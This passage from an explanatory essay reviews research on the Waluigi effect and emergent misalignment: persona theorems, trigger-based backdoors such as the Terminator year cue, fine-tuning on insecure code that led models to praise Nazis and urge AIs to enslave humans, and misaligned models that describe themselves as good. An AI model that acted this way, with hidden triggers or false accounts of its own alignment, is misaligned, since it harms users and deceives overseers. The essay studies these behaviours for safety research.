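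| Pretraining text | Training for loyalty | Training for list order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Both explanations predict an effect | Only the concept explanation predicts one |
| Stories of betrayal removed | Only the concept explanation predicts one | Only the concept explanation predicts one |

In each case, the researchers would also have to measure how easy it was to get the opposite before the training.

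Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but filtering on the necessary scale is possible. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al.) used a blocklist to remove 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including ones about fictional machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*. The resulting model chose bad actions less often, which suggests that what a model reads about AIs affects how it expects an AI to behave. The narrative explanation requires this effect. But the blocklist removed nearly all discussion of AI, not just stories in which a loyal machine turns on its makers, so it is hard to tell which documents mattered.

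If stories cause the effect, it should also weaken as the training data change. A commenter predicted this in 2023, arguing that early models were trained on very few conversations with helpful AI assistants and so relied on patterns from human characters and fiction. Training on conversations in which the assistant stays helpful, or recovers after a small lapse, would teach models that assistants are a different sort of character. Tice and colleagues did roughly this with documents about well-behaved AIs, which reduced bad choices far more than the filter did.

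### Does a good character eventually turn bad?

Nardo also made a bolder conjecture, that bad characters are attractors, meaning that in a long enough conversation the model will end up playing one and keep playing it. Nardo's argument is that polite people are always polite, while rude people are sometimes polite too. A single rude reply therefore rules out the polite character, but no number of polite replies can rule out the rude one.

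A commenter showed what is wrong with this, using a character who always says A and another who says A or B with equal probability. Suppose the model starts with even odds between them. Each A is twice as likely to come from the good character, so after n of them the odds are 2ⁿ to 1 in the good character's favour, and the bad one has a probability of

1/(2ⁿ + 1).

The chance that the next token is B is half of that. These are the figures as the As accumulate:

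| As so far | Probability of the bad character | Chance that the next token is B | Chance that a text of this length contains a B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 25% |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 43.8% |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1/66 | 48.4% |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 1/2,050 | 49.95% |

The chance that a B ever appears approaches one half and never exceeds it, because updating the weights on the two characters after each token has the same result as picking one character at the start and keeping to it. Half the time the model picks the good character, which never produces a B, however long the text. The bad character's probability never reaches zero, but it falls so fast that the remaining chances of a switch add up to very little. Nardo conceded that the original argument was sloppy.

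Another commenter pointed out that part of the argument still holds because models have limited memory. If a model can use only the last ten tokens, the bad character's probability never falls below 1/1,025. Each new token then has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being B, so a B is certain to appear eventually, after about 2,050 more tokens on average.

However, the switch is permanent only if the bad character stops pretending once it has been exposed. The commenter assumed that it would say only B from then on. If it instead keeps choosing evenly between A and B, it will produce ten As in a row after 2,046 tokens on average. The model's context then contains only As, and the model again assigns a probability close to 1 to the character being good. Over a very long text, the model would spend about half its time in each state, so neither is an attractor.

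A longer memory also makes the first switch much rarer. Each extra token of memory doubles the wait, so a model with a memory of 100 tokens would write about 2.5 × 10³⁰ tokens before the first B. Current models can take in far more than 100 tokens. But real villains are subtler than this one. A character who misbehaves in only one token in 1,000, and who starts with a probability of 50%, would still have a probability of 27% after 1,000 good tokens. If a character behaves perfectly until a certain phrase appears, good tokens before that phrase wouldn't lower its probability.

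Nardo fell back on the suggestion that the bad characters left after training are those who pretend from the beginning, each with its own trigger. This may be true of some models, but it is a different claim, because if a switch needs a trigger, a polite chatbot does not drift towards rudeness by itself. A long conversation is then dangerous only because the trigger is more likely to come up.

Nardo's main evidence for the conjecture came from Sydney. In published transcripts, it sometimes turned rude, once after a question about when *Avatar* was showing, and Nardo had never seen it become polite again. But people are more likely to publish a conversation that goes badly wrong than one that recovers. One commenter found that ChatGPT usually went back to normal after a single harmful answer, although this was not a rigorous test either. Nardo later accepted that the switch is not inevitable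 and that models can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

### More pretenders, fewer villains

Training could make disguised bad characters more likely while making bad behaviour rarer. Suppose before training, 50% of the characters a model might write are kind, 45% are openly unkind and 5% are unkind but pretend to be kind. Training on kind replies rules out the openly unkind ones. The other two groups give equally kind replies, so their relative sizes stay the same, and the pretenders' share rises from 5% to 9% (5/55).

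| Character | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | 50% | 91% |
| Openly unkind | 45% | 0% |
| Pretending to be kind | 5% | 9% |

The pretenders have nearly doubled their share, but unkind characters as a whole have fallen from 50% to 9%. A commenter on Nardo's essay similarly argued that selecting for helpfulness makes a model more helpful but also favours harmful things that look helpful most of the time, so any harm that remains is likely to be strange.

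On this account, training makes a model less likely to give an unkind reply to someone who simply asks for one, but may make it more likely to give one to someone who knows how to expose a character that was only pretending to be kind. Nardo's definition covers both cases, which may be why readers disagreed about whether ordinary experience with chatbots supported it.

### A theorem about opposed personas

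A more formal argument for the effect comes from Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They also treat a model as a combination of personas, but they average the personas' log probabilities instead of their probabilities. If persona i gives an outcome o the probability Pᵢ(o) and has weight βᵢ, the whole model's probability P(o) satisfies

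log P(o) = β₁ log P₁(o) + β₂ log P₂(o) + … + βₙ log Pₙ(o) − log Z,

where the weights add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging in this way suits neural networks, which compute logits by adding up contributions from different parts.

Under this rule, two personas can cancel each other out. Suppose a kind persona favours a kind reply over a cruel one by 4 in log odds, or about 55 to 1. A cruel persona favours the cruel reply equally strongly, and an indifferent one has no preference:

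| | Kind persona's weight | Cruel persona's weight | Indifferent persona's weight | Log odds of a kind reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| After | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The model favours the kind reply by about 5 to 1 in both rows. Suppose a prompt then removes the kind persona's weight and divides it between the other two in proportion to their existing weights. With that prompt, the model would favour the cruel reply by about 2 to 1 before the change and about 7 to 1 after it. Cruelty would have become easier to elicit without any sign of it in ordinary use, as Nardo's claim requires.

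Lee and colleagues prove that something like this must happen if the model as a whole has to stay close to where it started. Let vᵢ be persona i's log probabilities minus their average, with averages taken over the outcomes that the original model produces. Write ‖v‖ for the typical size of v (its root mean square), and ⟨v, w⟩ for the average product of v and w, which is negative if the two personas tend to favour opposite outcomes. Suppose training raises the weight of the good persona, H, by δ, and the typical change in the model's log probabilities must not exceed ε. The main steps are short if we ignore terms that vanish for small changes:

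1. The change in the model's log probabilities is each persona's v multiplied by the change in its weight, all added together.
2. Multiply this change by v_H and take the average. The result cannot be larger than ε‖v_H‖, because an average product is never larger than the product of the typical sizes.
3. The good persona contributes δ‖v_H‖² to that average. If δ‖v_H‖ is greater than ε, this is already over the limit, so the other personas must contribute something negative. Either an opposed persona has gained weight or a similar one has lost it.

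If the opposed persona, W, is the exact mirror image of H, and only personas unrelated to H lose weight, then

increase in W's weight ≥ δ − ε/‖v_H‖.

In the table above, δ is 0.1 and ε is zero, so the cruel persona has to gain at least 0.1, as it does.

Lee and colleagues also state a special case in which W is the only opposed persona and none of the others loses weight. These conditions are incompatible with a tight limit on the overall change. The weights add up to 1, so if H gains weight and none of the others loses any, W must lose weight, which pushes the model even further in H's direction. This doesn't affect the general theorem, but H and W can both gain weight only if some other persona loses it.

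Real training probably does not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that the good persona gains a fixed amount of weight while the model as a whole changes little. Developers want the behaviour to change and do not care about the weight of any persona. Preference training penalises drift from the original model, but the best response to that penalty is to move a shorter distance towards the reward. Raising the good persona a lot and then cancelling most of the gain with a bad one would achieve nothing. If training instead raises the good persona only as far as the limit on change allows, δ‖v_H‖ is no larger than ε and the theorem doesn't require an opposed persona to gain any weight.

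Under another of the paper's theorems, any distribution of this kind can be split into any number of different personas, so we cannot tell from a model's outputs whether it contains a cruel persona with a weight of 0.2. Nardo noted a similar problem with the mixture picture, which can also be divided in more than one way. Lee and colleagues describe their result as a baseline for theory and do not claim that it identifies a mechanism in any particular model.

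### Bringing out the villain in order to suppress it

The same paper proposes a remedy called Waluigi Shattering, which first brings out the opposed persona and then suppresses it. According to the paper's theorem, this can reduce the probability of a set of bad outcomes by strictly more than only reinforcing the good persona does under the same limit on overall change, at least for small changes.

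The reason is roughly geometric. A change of a given size reduces bad outcomes most when it moves the model directly away from them. Reinforcing the good persona may move the model at an angle to that direction, because being kind involves much more than not being cruel. If the angle is 60 degrees, the change achieves half of the possible reduction. If suppressing the bad persona moves the model at 30 degrees instead, the change achieves 87%.

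This leaves out the downside of bringing out the bad persona and the risk that training will teach the model to hide it. Experiments with 4chan text and with documents about misbehaving AIs give the general idea some support, since in both, a model that had been trained on more bad examples could end up better behaved after treatment.

But training on good examples worked even better. After assistant training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, Tice and colleagues' ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. This comparison doesn't directly test the theorem, which holds the total amount of change fixed, but it gives developers little reason to train a bad character first.

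### The two Terminators

The experiment that looks most like the Waluigi effect comes from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, as described in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned a model only on good behaviour, with goals that matched those of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*, a killer robot reprogrammed to protect a boy. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it took on the goals of that film's bad Terminator, which comes to kill the boy's future mother.

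This matches Nardo's prediction in one respect. Fine-tuning picked out a character, which was the harder part, and a small extra cue then reversed the character's goals. The cue was a year, and choosing one year from a century takes only 6.6 bits of information.

Yet the model probably recalled the malevolent Terminator that the films associate with 1984, rather than reversing the good one. A general tendency to turn good characters into bad ones would not explain why that particular year triggered the change.

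The paper's other experiments also point to recall. Fine-tuning a model to use outdated names for birds made it behave in other ways as if it were the 19th century, such as describing the telegraph as a recent invention. Fine-tuning another model on 90 harmless facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, led it to adopt a Hitler persona. Neither result involves an opposite. In each case, the model seems to have inferred from a few details who would write such text, then filled in the rest from its earlier training data.

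A better test would be to invent a benevolent robot, train a model on its goals, and see whether a date or other harmless cue turned the model malevolent. Researchers could also give the Terminator's name and the year 1984 to the original model. If it turned malevolent as readily as the fine-tuned model, training on the good Terminator would have identified the character without making its bad version easier to reach.

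The result is still worrying for developers, whether or not it involves negation, because people who check training data for harmful examples would find none in a set of benevolent goals. The risk seems greatest for characters that already have a famous bad version, and "AI assistant" may be one of them because so many stories are about machines that turn on people.

### How well assistants play villains

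If changing the sign of a character were easy, a model that plays heroes well should play villains almost as well. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. They gave each model a character's profile and a scene, told it to perform as an expert actor, and had another model mark the inconsistencies in its performance. These are the average scores:

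| Moral level | Score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good characters | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as the cruel young king Joffrey in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

The scoring formula gives an idea of what these differences mean. It is

5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T,

where D is the total severity of all the inconsistencies, M is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A four-turn scene with a single inconsistency of severity 4 scores 3.2, and one with a single inconsistency of severity 5 scores 2.6. So the average villain is worse than the average hero by about as much as one slightly more serious mistake.

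Models had most trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression. We would expect roughly this from a model that gets the sign of a villain's traits right but plays the details badly. Most of the decline also came between flawed heroes and egoists, before the characters became malicious. Feng and colleagues had similar difficulty steering a model towards self-interest, so selfishness may be harder to get from an assistant than its simple definition suggests.

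Yi and colleagues attribute the models' poor performance as villains to safety training, and report that highly safety-aligned models did particularly badly. But they did not test base models, so safety training may not be the whole cause. Villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection they drew on, and models may have read fewer good examples of villains. A convincing manipulator may also be harder to write than a convincing saint. And because the scores measure skill at playing villains, a model that scores poorly might still be easy to turn into one.

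### Comparing models before and after training

A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* proposed an early direct test, which was to check whether a model trained on human preferences produces more of the opposite behaviour than its base model does. Another commenter pointed out that assistant training makes models better at following all kinds of prompts, including strange ones. The comparison therefore needs some care, since an assistant might play a cruel character better than its base model only because it plays every character better.

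*When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) comes fairly close, although it starts with models that had already been trained to follow instructions. It measured how harmful their replies were with and without a harmful persona in the prompt, and then again after further alignment training by supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Higher scores are worse:

| Model | No persona | Harmful persona | Harmful persona after fine-tuning | Harmful persona after DPO |
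|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.113 | 0.619 | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.078 | 0.647 | 0.394 | 0.357 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.051 | 0.574 | 0.251 | 0.176 |

All three models became much more harmful when given a harmful persona, so their original training had not prevented them from playing such characters. But more alignment training made the same personas less harmful in every case, which is the opposite of what the Waluigi effect predicts. The models also became less faithful to their personas, but by a smaller proportion, which suggests they had not simply stopped playing their parts. In Gemma 3-4B, for example, fine-tuning reduced harmfulness by 40% and faithfulness by 10%.

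Tice and colleagues compared base models with the assistants made from them. Assistant training reduced bad choices in the models that had made them most often, but the model that had read about well-behaved AIs became slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this worsening, which might look like a small Waluigi effect, to a mismatch in topics. The safety examples in the assistant training were about toxic language and dangerous requests, whereas their questions were about deception and the pursuit of power. They found the same slight worsening in several other versions of the experiment.

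These questions measured what an AI would do by default, and none asked for a bad character. The nearest base-model comparison of that kind comes from research on emergent misalignment, where the training examples are themselves harmful. To test training on good examples, researchers could give a base model and the assistant trained from it the same descriptions of two characters, one cruel and one equally unusual but harmless, such as a pirate who speaks only in rhyme. If assistant training improved both portrayals equally, it would have made the model better at playing characters in general. Only a larger improvement for the cruel character would be evidence of the Waluigi effect.

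## Is emergent misalignment a learned concept with its sign flipped?

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a chatbot to write insecure code also led it to praise Nazis and suggest that AIs should enslave humans. The training examples had not mentioned Nazis or slavery. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if it acts against the intentions or interests of the people it should serve.

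Some readers of the emergent misalignment results concluded that models store goodness as a single concept, and that training on insecure code had flipped its sign. This differs from the Waluigi effect, which concerns training on good examples. But if a flip was the cause, a small amount of training could reverse all the good behavior a developer had taught. The argument from short descriptions suggests the same, since a concept's opposite takes little extra information to describe once the concept itself has been described.

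### The insecure-code experiment

The researchers found the effect by accident. According to Betley, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*, they had trained the models for an earlier project on whether a model can describe its own habits. When they asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the researchers checked whether they really were misaligned.

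The training data consisted of about 6,000 requests for simple Python code, each paired with a reply. As Evans explained in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the users seem to be novices, and the code in each reply has a security hole that the assistant doesn't mention. After fine-tuning GPT-4o and other models on these examples, the researchers asked them neutral questions unrelated to code. The models often answered normally, but sometimes offered dangerous advice or expressed admiration for Nazis.

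Three comparisons narrowed down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned.
- Models trained on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example for a computer security class, showed almost no misalignment.
- Models trained to accept harmful requests behaved quite differently. The models trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests.

The second comparison is the most informative because the assistant writes insecure code there too, so the code alone doesn't cause the misalignment. The cause seems to be what giving such code to an unsuspecting user implies about the assistant.

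The size of the effect depends on the model, the data and the grading. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with a stricter definition of misalignment that counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers. GPT-4o gave such answers 17.7% of the time after training on insecure code and 61.5% after training on subtly wrong health advice. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) scored answers for alignment from 0 to 100. GPT-4o averaged 93 before training, 96 after training on secure code and 68 after training on insecure code. GPT-4.1, a newer model, fell from 93 to 42 after training on insecure code.

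Evans also described two variations. In one, the researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained another model on the results, leaving out the instruction. The lists contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, and some misalignment appeared when questions resembled the training prompts. In the other, they trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, and the misalignment appeared only when the trigger was present.

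### A flipped sign or a familiar villain?

According to the sign-flip explanation, a model has one direction that runs from bad to good, with secure code, sound advice and decent politics all at the good end. Training the model to write insecure code would push it towards the bad end in everything else too. Yudkowsky, who had warned about sign errors in 2017, suggested something like this when the result came out, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. He said good things seemed to be getting tangled up "as a central preference vector", and that the training had turned this vector towards evil.

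Yudkowsky thought this result was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, because training on one kind of good behaviour might improve the others, though he called the idea extremely speculative. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website of his later book, describes the result as a minor positive update. Quanta Magazine (2025) suggested that AI seems to separate good things from bad without preferring either.

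The rival explanation is that training selects a villainous character that the model learned in pretraining. Evans points out that a good assistant is unlikely to write insecure code and a malicious one is more likely to, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. The assistant could fit the training data by being malicious only about code, but no training example rewards it for staying good elsewhere. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with Evans, says he thinks the model is most likely playing a role.

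To illustrate how this could work with invented numbers, suppose the odds that an assistant is a villain start at 1 to 10,000, and that a villain writes unrequested insecure code half the time, compared with 1% for a good assistant. Each such example multiplies the odds by 50, so after three examples they are 12.5 to 1 in favour of the villain. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the odds would not change. Real training is far slower, but the calculation explains why a request makes such a difference.

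Flipping the sign of a learned concept and adopting a villain persona can look alike in a single model, but their effects differ between models that start from different places. Suppose a trained assistant sits at +3 on a scale from evil to good, and a base model, with no settled character, sits at +0.5. Flipping the sign moves them to −3 and −0.5, so the assistant becomes much worse than the base model. Evidence for a villain persona instead shifts both models by about the same amount. If that shift is −4, the assistant ends up at −1 and the base model at −3.5, so the base model becomes worse than the assistant.

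There are other ways to distinguish the explanations:

| Test | A pure sign flip predicts | A villain persona predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Train a base model on insecure code | Little misalignment | Clear misalignment |
| First teach the assistant that a harmless word is forbidden | It starts using the word | It has no particular reason to use the word |
| Compare models trained on different harmful data | The same change in all of them | Different changes, if they become different villains |
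| Give the model a moral questionnaire | High ratings become low and low ones high | The ratings a villain would give |

The second test adapts Mowshowitz's suggestion to use the word "Shibboleth". It checks for a flip of everything that assistant training taught. If only a general direction from bad to good changes sign, the model might ignore the word, unless it had learned to treat saying it as wrong.

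Mowshowitz doubts that the models are reversing their assistant training. Many of the evil things they do, presumably including writing 666, are things OpenAI probably never had to forbid. Assistants also learn many habits that are neither good nor evil, and these don't seem to reverse. Yudkowsky similarly noted that the models had not forgotten how to speak English. Mowshowitz thinks they become "antinormative", doing whatever seems superficially worst, and that a true inversion would look different.

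### One direction that controls several models

The best evidence for a simple switch comes from models' activations. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful or incorrect answers about a single topic, such as medicine. In a model with 14 billion weights, they subtracted the average activations for aligned answers from the average for misaligned answers, which gave them a direction of 5,120 numbers. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned.

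They could also remove the direction from a misaligned model. If h is an activation and v is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, removal replaces h with

h − (h · v)v,

which leaves no trace of v in the activation. This realigned the model. Directions from differently trained models had cosine similarities above 0.8, and one model's direction could realign others.

These results show that misalignment can depend on very few numbers, as we would expect if a sign had flipped. However, removing a direction is different from reversing it. Deleting a villain direction would also produce a well-behaved assistant if the rest of the model was still good.

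Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for latents that control misalignment. Among 2.1 million latents in GPT-4o, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after training on bad advice, then steered the model with each one. A latent they call "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

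This favours the villain explanation, since the direction seems to represent a type of speaker rather than the negative of good behaviour. Several other powerful latents were related to sarcasm. One was active on sarcastic descriptions of what not to do, which suggests models may learn some opposites from people who say the reverse of what they mean. Reasoning models that OpenAI rewarded for bad answers also sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

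OpenAI also found that adding the assistant latent brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, without making the answers incoherent. But subtracting it from GPT-4o had made the answers whimsical rather than hostile, so the villain persona does not seem to be the negation of the helpful assistant.

A single example can be enough to find a harmful direction. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) searched for four vectors, each meant to make Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct respond to a single prompt with a particular piece of harmful code, such as code that deletes every file on a server. Steering with any of these vectors, together with another that suppressed refusals, also changed the model's answers on other subjects. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model used words beginning with "surveil" in 2 to 27 of 100 answers,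 depending on the vector, and in none without steering.

So very little data is enough to specify some kind of general harmfulness. But the four vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities to each other of 0.22 to 0.37. Their similarity to a vector that made the model answer "Killing all humans" was only about 0.1, while two random vectors with 5,120 numbers typically have a similarity of about 0.01. The harmful vectors are therefore related, but they seem to produce bad behaviour in several ways rather than through a single mechanism. Stronger steering also made the answers less about evil in general and more about hacking.

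Misaligned models can also recover quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on secure code, and 120 examples cut its misalignment from 17.7% to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked almost as well. This looks like flipping a switch back, but in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues found that a similar recovery depended largely on answer length. They made a model misaligned with risky financial advice, and it recovered after about 40 good examples and then resisted further bad training. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Wang and colleagues used a different model and dataset, so their result may have a different cause, but researchers need to rule out differences between the good and bad examples, such as length, before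 they treat a quick recovery as evidence of a switch.

### Why general misalignment is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about everything or only about medicine. Both rules fit the training data, because all of the examples are medical. Models usually learn something more like the general rule, although most people would expect something closer to the narrow one.

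Soligo and colleagues trained a model to be misaligned only on medical questions by penalising changes in its answers about other subjects. Ordinary training produced bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. With the penalty, the model gave bad answers to up to 65% of medical questions and to none of the general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work nearly as well.

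They then compared the narrow and general solutions in several ways. Their measure of efficiency is how low the loss on the medical examples gets for a given size of update, where size means the length of the vector of changes. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller update. To measure stability, they replaced an update x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random noise at right angles to x, and ε sets how much of the update is noise. The square root keeps the update the same size if y is as long as x. As ε increased, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model also reverted to general misalignment.

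Efficiency and stability are both related to description length. If we encode an update by assuming that each weight change comes from a bell curve centred on zero, the part of the code length that depends on the update's size is proportional to the square of that size. That part is therefore 2.25 times as long for an update 1.5 times as large. A stable update needs fewer bits because its numbers can be less precise. If we can round each of 5,120 numbers twice as coarsely without raising the loss, we need one bit fewer per number, or 5,120 fewer in all.

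On these measures, general misalignment has a shorter description than narrow misalignment, given what the model has already learned. This supports the broader claim that training favours simple changes. It doesn't explain why the general change is simple, because reversing the sign of a good–evil direction and adopting the character of a stock villain from thousands of novels would both be short to describe.

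The general rule may also have an advantage because it doesn't require the model to classify each question as medical or not, which can be hard for a question about, say, jaw pain. Suppose a model following the general rule gives a bad answer a probability of 90%. A model following the narrow rule that assigns only a 95% probability to the question being medical would give that answer a probability of about 86%, if its probability for non-medical questions is 1%. Its loss would be 0.156 instead of 0.105, even though it has learned the narrow rule. Nobody has shown that this is the main cause, but it would favour general misalignment without opposites playing any role.

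Soligo and colleagues also found that, for its size, the general update had a greater effect on the model's predictions of pretraining text, so it seems to involve a distinction that is useful for predicting what people write. However, they acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested whether these can predict how a new model will generalise.

Reinforcement learning gives another reason to think that general misalignment takes little information to specify. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model trains on thousands of written answers, which might reveal a lot about the character who wrote them. Wang and colleagues instead let OpenAI's o3-mini write its own answers and rewarded it for incorrect ones. Each answer received only a single number as feedback, but the model still became broadly misaligned. They concluded that broad misalignment is "easy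 to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

### Models with no good character to invert

If emergent misalignment reversed what assistants learn from human feedback, it should not occur in base models, but Evans reports that it does. Base models fine-tuned on insecure code usually answer every question with more code, so the researchers put their questions in the same format as the coding prompts. In that format, the base models were more misaligned than the models trained to follow instructions. Evans therefore answered no when people asked whether emergent misalignment was a kind of Waluigi effect that depended on human feedback.

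The shift from +0.5 to −3.5 would produce this pattern, whereas a sign flip would produce the reverse. Base models also tend to follow their training data more closely, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, if fine-tuning flipped the assistant's good character, it is hard to see why a base model would become at least as misaligned as an assistant. The model could still have learned a general distinction between good and bad from pretraining, and fine-tuning could then push it towards the bad side without flipping the sign of what it learned.

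Wang and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests, on bad advice. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the versions without safety training became considerably more misaligned than those with it. So more training in good behaviour did not lead to more misalignment, as it might have if the models were inverting what they had learned.

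### Directions that fail to transfer

Soligo and colleagues' shared direction does not seem to exist in every misaligned model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted directions from models trained on a wider range of data. Their comparisons used Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and these are the average cosine similarities across layers:

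| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

Training on the "unpopular tastes", answers such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also cause misalignment. The directions from two datasets were similar when both contained ordinary conversation, whatever the subject, but not when one contained code. Putting the same bad medical advice into code made the directions much less alike. Changing the format also reduced the misalignment that training caused, by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets tested.

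Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are almost at right angles, so removing one should hardly change the component along the other. The insecure-code direction may therefore have included something that suppressed the medical model's misalignment. Whatever the reason, a single good–evil direction with two signs would not produce these results.

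The villain explanation does not easily account for another of their results. They measured how far each of 822 questions was from the training data in the original model's activations, then trained the model and scored its answers for evil. Answers to questions closer to the training data were more evil. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would mean that a closer question always received a more evil answer. A general switch to evil, or to a villain who is evil about everything, would not obviously depend on distance.

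Li and colleagues also told four models to be evil in a prompt. The average correlation between distance and evil in these models was close to zero (−0.08), compared with −0.75 for models trained on insecure code. But it ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, so the contrast between prompting and training is less clear than it first appears. The strong correlations are also partly due to the method, because the researchers grouped up to 20 questions at a time and reported the layer that gave the best result.

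### What misaligned models say about morality

A questionnaire can test for a sign flip fairly directly. Costa and Vicente had models answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5 while playing 100 ordinary characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide. If training only reversed the answers, a rating of r would become 5 − r. The 0s and 5s would swap, so their combined share would stay the same.

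In GPT-4o, that share rose from 19% before fine-tuning to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Secure code also raised it, to 48%, so about half of the increase seems to come from fine-tuning on code of any kind. On a personality questionnaire, only insecure code raised the share of extreme answers, which was 30% before fine-tuning, 27% after secure code and 60% after insecure code. So harmful training made the characters' views cruder, which reversal alone cannot explain. Repeated answers to the same question also became less consistent.

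Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and keep them consistent, perhaps as well as making the assistant more villainous. They call this persona-model collapse. In Qwen3-235B, they found that activations for 1,000 characters varied along fewer effective dimensions after training on insecure code. In the last layer, the number of effective dimensions fell by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code, but averaged over all layers the difference from secure code was only about half a point. Neither a simple shift nor a sign flip can explain the fall, because moving all the characters' activations by the same amount in one direction, or reflecting them all across a line, would leave the number unchanged.

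Costa and Vicente had the original models play eight toxic characters, such as a vengeful prison guard, and these characters gave low ratings to care and fairness. The insecure-code versions of the same models, answering as themselves, still rated care and fairness highly. Most of them also gave higher ratings to loyalty, authority and purity, so they rated nearly everything highly. These answers don't fit a reversed moral code or a villain answering honestly, because both would produce low ratings for care and fairness.

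### Models that act badly and describe themselves as good

Perhaps these models still describe themselves as good when asked. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six harmful datasets and compared each resulting model's behaviour with how it described itself. They showed each model descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a harmful one, and asked which it resembled more. They also sampled ten answers from each model to each of 350 questions, and counted the questions that received at least one clearly harmful answer.

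| Training data | Chose the harmful description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first group "coherent personas" and the others "inverted personas". "Inverted" here means that a model's description of itself contradicts its behaviour, not that its values are the reverse of a good assistant's. Both groups behave harmfully, so if either had inverted values, both would.

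The models' recognition of their own answers followed the same pattern. When choosing between their own answer and an invented one, the insecure-code model recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones. The financial model recognised 99% of its harmful answers. Llama 3.1 70B showed a smaller difference between the datasets in the same direction.

A preliminary analysis found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model, so the two can apparently change separately. If training had reversed a single concept of goodness, we would expect behaviour and self-description to change together. However, the inverted personas did rate themselves as somewhat more misaligned on other questions than the original model did.

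The villain explanation could account for both groups, because some villains boast and others lie. But it is difficult to refute unless its supporters predict which training data will produce which kind of villain. Weckauff and colleagues do not know what distinguishes the datasets. Their result also means that developers who only asked a model whether it was aligned would miss half of these cases.

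### Forecasting how far bad behaviour spreads

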